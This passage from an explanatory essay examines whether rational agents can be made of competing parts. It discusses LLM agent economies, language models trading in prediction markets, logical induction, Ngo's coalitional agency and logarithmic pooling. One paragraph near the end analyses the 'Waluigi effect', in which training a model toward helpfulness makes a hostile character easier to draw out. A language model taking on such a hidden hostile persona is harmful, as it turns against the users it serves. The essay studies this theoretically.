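The results on financial research are stronger. There the economy averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

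| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| No auction | 48.0% |
| No copying of successful agents | 33.5% |
| No revision of failed agents | 26.0% |

Most of the improvement evidently came from rewriting the agents' instructions, and the auction added less than five points. Since wealth determines which agents get copied or replaced, the result is some evidence that the payments reward useful agents, but weak evidence that auctions are a good way to choose actions.

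When Qi and colleagues added a generalist that could use every tool, its numbers rose briefly and then fell back to one, while the specialists kept multiplying. In a market of Kelly bettors who all bet on the same event, the most accurate trader usually ends up with nearly all the money. In Qi and colleagues' market, agents can specialise in different steps of a task, so several kinds can earn enough to survive. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) describes a related system in which agents bid for the right to speak and learned to stay silent more often when their shared budget was small.

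In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can pool their knowledge through prices. Three models took turns trading on a yes-or-no question with Hanson's logarithmic market maker. Each had private clues, and the three models' clues together determined the answer. In theory, fully rational traders should bring the price to the right answer in every version of the experiment, because each can infer what the others know from the others' trades.

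Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. The median price of the correct answer was close to $1 in the two easiest versions, 73 cents in a harder one and 50 cents in the hardest. A price of 50 cents gives no information. The hardest version resembles a puzzle where people must work out whether their own faces are dirty by watching how others react. In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest they failed about as often as the earlier models, but their prices tended to stay near 50 cents instead of moving strongly toward the wrong answer.

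These failures suggest that replacing simple rules with clever traders won't necessarily improve a market's beliefs if the answer depends on long chains of reasoning about what other traders know. They are not evidence against logical induction, because its traders don't need any insight into one another.

### A logical inductor in Python

At least one group has written a working version of the logical induction algorithm, although Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend it for practical use. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* follows the original algorithm closely, except that the user supplies the traders one at a time. The full algorithm lists every possible program, which would make even small tests impractical.

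Its example runs for two updates. After the first, the price of "the sky is blue" is $1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is zero. Since the first sentence implies the second, a new trader could sell the first for $1, buy the second for nothing and make at least $1 whatever colour the sky is. The criterion allows this because it puts no limits on early prices. But a program with a handful of traders isn't a logical inductor, so its output can't show how quickly the full algorithm learns.

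The search for prices soon makes longer runs impossible. If each price has to be right to a tenth of a cent, there are about 1,000 possible prices for each sentence, so ten sentences have about 10^30 combinations of prices. Nobody seems to have published a run with enough traders and enough days to show incoherent prices becoming coherent.

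## What does the model show about bounded agents that stay non-unitary?

A logical inductor's beliefs may stay incoherent for a very long time, and this is the basis of an argument that a rational agent need not be unitary:

- An agent with limited computing power has to withstand only exploiters whose computing power is also limited.
- Withstanding them requires coherent beliefs eventually, but not on any particular day.
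- On every particular day, traders with conflicting strategies still have money.
- So an agent can be rational by this standard without being unitary.

The exploiters have to be weaker than the agent, not just limited. A trader with enough computing power to run the agent's program can calculate the agent's price for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents", so it knows which side of the bet will win. It can then place a fixed order, which satisfies the rule that orders must be continuous. No program can therefore post prices that withstand every trader able to run it. In logical induction, the traders run in polynomial time, and the algorithm that sets the prices takes far longer.

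The claim about eventual coherence is true but too weak. A fully coherent reasoner would price every theorem of arithmetic at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. No program can do this even for a day, because its prices would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. So every program that prices all the sentences of arithmetic has incoherent beliefs, whether or not it contains traders. The logical induction criterion limits how much an efficient trader can gain from that incoherence.

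Solvency is a weak condition, because the algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and so some copies of even the worst trader always have money. But if the tenth trader on the list has lost $100, the copies that can still trade have a combined weight of 2^(−110), less than one part in 10^33. Conflict between traders matters more while neither side has been proved right. If the deductive process does not confirm the output of the slow program prg on input 10 until day 1,024, a trader that bought "prg(10) = 0" on day 10 and another that sold it can both hold their positions for about a thousand days.

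Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "unitary" means. An agent can be non-unitary because its prices are incoherent, so no single coherent set of beliefs describes it, or because traders who bet against each other stay solvent, so it has many parts. Neither condition implies the other, and neither involves incomplete preferences, because a logical inductor has no preferences.

"Rational" also overstates what the criterion requires. An agent can assign absurd prices to everything for a million days and still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

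### Many parts without incoherence

If every trader's probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1, so does any weighted average of them. If every trader thinks rain tomorrow morning is no more likely than rain tomorrow, the same is true of any weighted average. A market of coherent Kelly bettors is therefore coherent every day, no matter how much the traders disagree or how money moves between them.

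An agent without parts can also be incoherent. A program with one simple rule, to price every sentence at zero until it finds a proof of it, may price both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation at zero.

| | Coherent every day | Incoherent on some days |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | A single Bayesian weather forecaster | A program that prices every sentence at zero until it finds a proof |
| Many traders | Coherent Kelly bettors on the weather | A logical inductor |

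A logical inductor's early incoherence comes from limited deduction, and more traders tend to reduce it. For example, the prices of φ and its double negation can differ forever if no trader in the market compares them, and adding a trader that does removes the difference.

In mathematics, limited deduction produces both the traders' disagreements and the incoherence, so it is easy to mistake the disagreements for the cause. Two coherent forecasters can disagree about rain, but if they were fully coherent they couldn't disagree about a digit of π, because each would already know it. When traders bet against each other on a digit, at least one of them hasn't worked it out.

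### A disagreement that never ends

Opposing traders can survive forever when they bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Suppose the two Kelly bettors with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 bet on such a sentence instead of on rain. No proof ever arrives, so no money changes hands, and the price stays at 60 cents for the sentence and 40 cents for its negation.

The same thing can happen in a logical inductor. A trader with a budget of $5 might spend $1 on the sentence on the first day and then halve its spending each day. It can't lose more than $2, so Budgeter never blocks it. Another trader can sell the sentence while limiting its risk in the same way. Both keep trading forever, in amounts that shrink towards zero. The price still converges to a single, coherent value, so someone who saw only the limiting prices could not tell that the traders had ever disagreed.

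This is the clearest case of an agent that always has opposing parts and still ends up with coherent beliefs. The result depends on the bet never settling. Two equally accurate Kelly bettors can also survive forever on bets that do settle, but the price keeps swinging between their beliefs.

### One currency and one market maker

The traders in a logical inductor all use the same currency, and none of them needs to have a goal. When one trader buys φ and another sells it, their opposing trades need not thwart any goal, so it may seem wrong to call this a conflict.

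This objection hardly matters for a model of belief, because rules that push a price in opposite directions are enough to make a mechanism plural. But it is decisive against using these traders to model conflicting desires. A shared currency works because a dollar earned on the digits of π is worth as much as a dollar earned on the weather. David and John had no common unit for their tastes in pizza, so they had to bargain.

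The algorithm is also more centralised than an ordinary market, since MarketMaker sets every price. But MarketMaker doesn't take the proofs as input, so all the knowledge in its prices comes from the traders. This is a reason not to treat MarketMaker as the real agent and the traders as just its subroutines.

The traders' separate budgets also matter. If the traders shared one budget, one trader's losses could hide another's gains, so a single trader with the sum of all their strategies and one budget could not replace them. This algorithm therefore depends on having separate traders, although a different algorithm might meet the criterion without them.

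### Stronger opponents and merging parts

Someone who can run prg in advance can take unlimited money from a logical inductor. Becoming unitary would not prevent this, because any program that has to post prices can lose without limit to an opponent who can run it. A person who suspects that an opponent is much stronger can protect themselves by refusing to bet, whether or not their beliefs are coherent.

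A finite loss is harder to dismiss, because the criterion allows a trader to gain any bounded amount. An agent with only $1,000 can withstand exploitation in this sense and still go bankrupt if the bound is $100,000. The argument therefore applies best to agents that can survive their early mistakes.

An agent might also be non-unitary only temporarily. Selection can leave one Kelly bettor with nearly all the money, and contracts like those in *Why Not Subagents?* can give a group a single set of preferences.

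In a logical inductor, selection among traders never finishes, because a new trader starts every day and harder questions keep arriving as the easier ones settle. Contracts remove incomplete preferences if somebody can enforce them, but the agent still has separate parts, just as David and John are still two people after they sign. The Portuguese man o' war is a more extreme case from biology. It looks like a single jellyfish but is a colony of specialised organisms that can't survive alone. One organism forms the float, and others sting, digest or reproduce.

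### Coalitions that bargain

Traders without goals can't represent a person torn between ambitions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an account of such agents in *Coalitional agency*. He first assumes that an agent's goals behave like agents themselves, with their own interests, including survival. These goals bargain with a general drive to make them simpler and more systematic. Outside incentives affect the strength of each side's position but don't dictate the result.

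Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose most important goal is for their soul to reach heaven, but who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. To keep the goal unchanged, this person would have to base every decision on elaborate hypotheticals about a world with a god. They could instead abandon the goal or adapt it, for instance by trying to avoid torture while alive, and how much of the original goal survives depends on the bargain.

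In a betting market, a Kelly bettor with poor forecasts loses money and therefore influence. But in a coalition, a childhood goal can keep its influence even when the person's later goals are far more sophisticated, because an earlier bargain protects it. This seems closer to how people treat old commitments, but it also means nothing automatically corrects a bad allocation of influence.

Ngo calls the account speculative and raises objections to each assumption. Researchers still debate whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, so assuming that parts of them do is even more speculative. Training may change a neural network's goals without giving them any chance to bargain. And no outside authority makes a later self keep an earlier self's promises. He tentatively answers that people who break their past selves' commitments have little reason to expect their future selves to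 keep their current ones, so self-trust may be worth protecting. Without some such mechanism, the coalition has the same weakness as David and John's contract.

Ngo points out that merging goals into one utility function can give crude results. Suppose two people each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so a tiny bribe could decide the matter. The example depends on an unusual assumption, though. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, maximizing a weighted sum will usually split the cake. Ngo's better point is that the two people would have to report their own tastes, and each could gain by lying.

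He has since sketched an agent whose parts form beliefs through a prediction market, bid in an auction for the right to act, and vote on values. The parts vote on values instead of betting on them because no event settles which values are right. Logical induction provides theorems about the market, and the work of Oesterheld and colleagues provides theorems about the auction, but the combination is still a sketch.

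### Multiplying beliefs instead of averaging them

Lee and colleagues, who include Ngo, studied mathematically when the parts of an agent gain by combining. Their rule for combining the parts' probabilities is called logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P_1(o)^β_1 × P_2(o)^β_2 × …

Here P_i is part i's distribution over outcomes, the β's are weights that sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since each part values an outcome at the logarithm of its own probability for it, a part's gain from joining is

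H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the relative entropy of the combined distribution with respect to the part's own, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So a part gains only if the combined distribution is more concentrated than its own by enough to outweigh the relative entropy.

This formula shows why averaging can't benefit every part. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the parts' gains is never positive, and one part can gain only if another loses. Multiplying probabilities can instead concentrate them on outcomes the parts agree about. In the earlier example, where one part assigns 90%, 9% and 1% and the other assigns 90%, 1% and 9%, averaging the two equally gives each part a loss of 0.088, while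 logarithmic pooling gives each a gain of 0.040.

With two outcomes, not even logarithmic pooling can benefit both parts. If x is the combined probability of rain and x_i is the part's own, its gain is

(x − x_i) × ln(x_i/(1 − x_i)).

If two equally weighted parts assign rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, x is about 0.62. The first part loses 0.25 because rain is now less likely than under its own distribution. The second, which favours dry weather, loses 0.09 because rain is now more likely. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 instead, x is 0.71, so the first part loses 0.12 and the second gains 0.04.

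Even with three outcomes, some pairs of parts can't form a coalition that benefits both, whatever their weights. Suppose one part gives outcome A 90% and splits the rest evenly between B and C, while the other gives B 90% and splits the rest evenly between A and C. The first gains only if the coalition gives A more than 90%, and the second only if it gives B more than 90%, so they can't both gain. Lee and colleagues prove that when a coalition does benefit every part, slightly altered parts can produce any combined distribution close enough to the original and still all gain.

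A coalition can benefit a part without benefiting the smaller parts inside it. The part with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% could itself be an equal pool of two smaller parts, one with probabilities of 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%, and the other with about 96.4%, 3.2% and 0.4%. When the larger part joins the coalition, it gains 0.04, but the second smaller part loses 0.15 because it already gave the favourite 96.4% and the coalition gives it only 94%. So an arrangement that satisfies every member of a group may not satisfy the competing motives within each member.

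Averaging the parts' probabilities, as Kelly markets do, gives the same result as picking one part at random by weight and letting it decide alone. Under logarithmic pooling, any part can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. This makes logarithmic pooling closer to Wentworth's committee, where each member can block a change.

Markets can follow either rule, though. If traders have a constant aversion to risk in dollar terms, as in some of He and Treich's examples, the market price combines their beliefs by logarithmic pooling. But these traders stake the same amounts whether they are rich or poor, so a good record doesn't give them more influence over the price. Kelly bettors can't all gain in Lee and colleagues' sense, but those with better records grow richer and so have more influence over the price.

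*Hierarchical Agency* proposes another test: a theory of composite agents should use the same type of object at every level. Logarithmic pooling passes, because the parts and the whole are both probability distributions. A market of Kelly bettors also passes, because it bets exactly as one Kelly bettor with all the money would, so it could be a single trader in a larger market. A logical inductor fails, because its parts are rules for trading and the whole is a list of prices.

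### Language models, institutions and minds

Most neural networks that choose among options, including language models, end by calculating a score for each option and converting the scores to probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that any way of writing those scores as a sum also expresses the probabilities as a logarithmic pool. Their mathematics therefore applies to a very wide range of networks, so the fact that it applies to a particular network is weak evidence that the network contains agents. Lee and colleagues say that the parts of the sum need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personas, or make sense to a human.

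They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful part while the model's overall output stays almost unchanged. They prove that an opposing part must then gain weight, unless a part that agrees with the helpful one loses weight. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since something has to cancel the change. The result explains the effect in a real model only if the model has such parts and training keeps its output that steady.

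An agent can be capable without having competing parts. A simple chess program, for example, can play well by searching through possible moves and scoring positions with one fixed rule.

An institution's parts can be identified without a theorem. Ngo gives the example of the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against central power ever since. He also worries about what Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which the boundaries between a firm's parts break down and the firm becomes increasingly dysfunctional. A coalition risks this if it lets every part weigh in on every decision. Giving each part its own area of responsibility might prevent it, though the parts would then have less chance to correct one another.

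The case for human minds is weaker. *Why Subagents?* suggests that people usually behave like a committee of utility maximisers. Evolution selects against waste, but it isn't obvious why it would select against preferences that depend on history, and human behaviour seems to depend on history a great deal. The committee model is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but Wentworth acknowledges that nobody has tested it rigorously.

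One commenter on *Why Subagents?* objected that unanimous agreement fits a well-integrated mind better than a procrastinator's, where groups of motives seem to compete for control. Another replied that only motives strong enough to block a particular decision need to count as committee members. That answers the objection but weakens the model, because a committee whose membership can change with every decision could fit almost any behaviour. But a fixed committee is hard to reconcile with people whose values change over the years.

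Logical induction adds little to the case that people are made up of inner parts. An undivided reasoner with limited time would also hold incoherent beliefs, so people's incoherent beliefs aren't evidence of inner parts. The theory also doesn't predict how coherent anyone should become in a lifetime. A person who lives to 80 has about 30,000 days, and the logical induction criterion allows any prices at all for that long.
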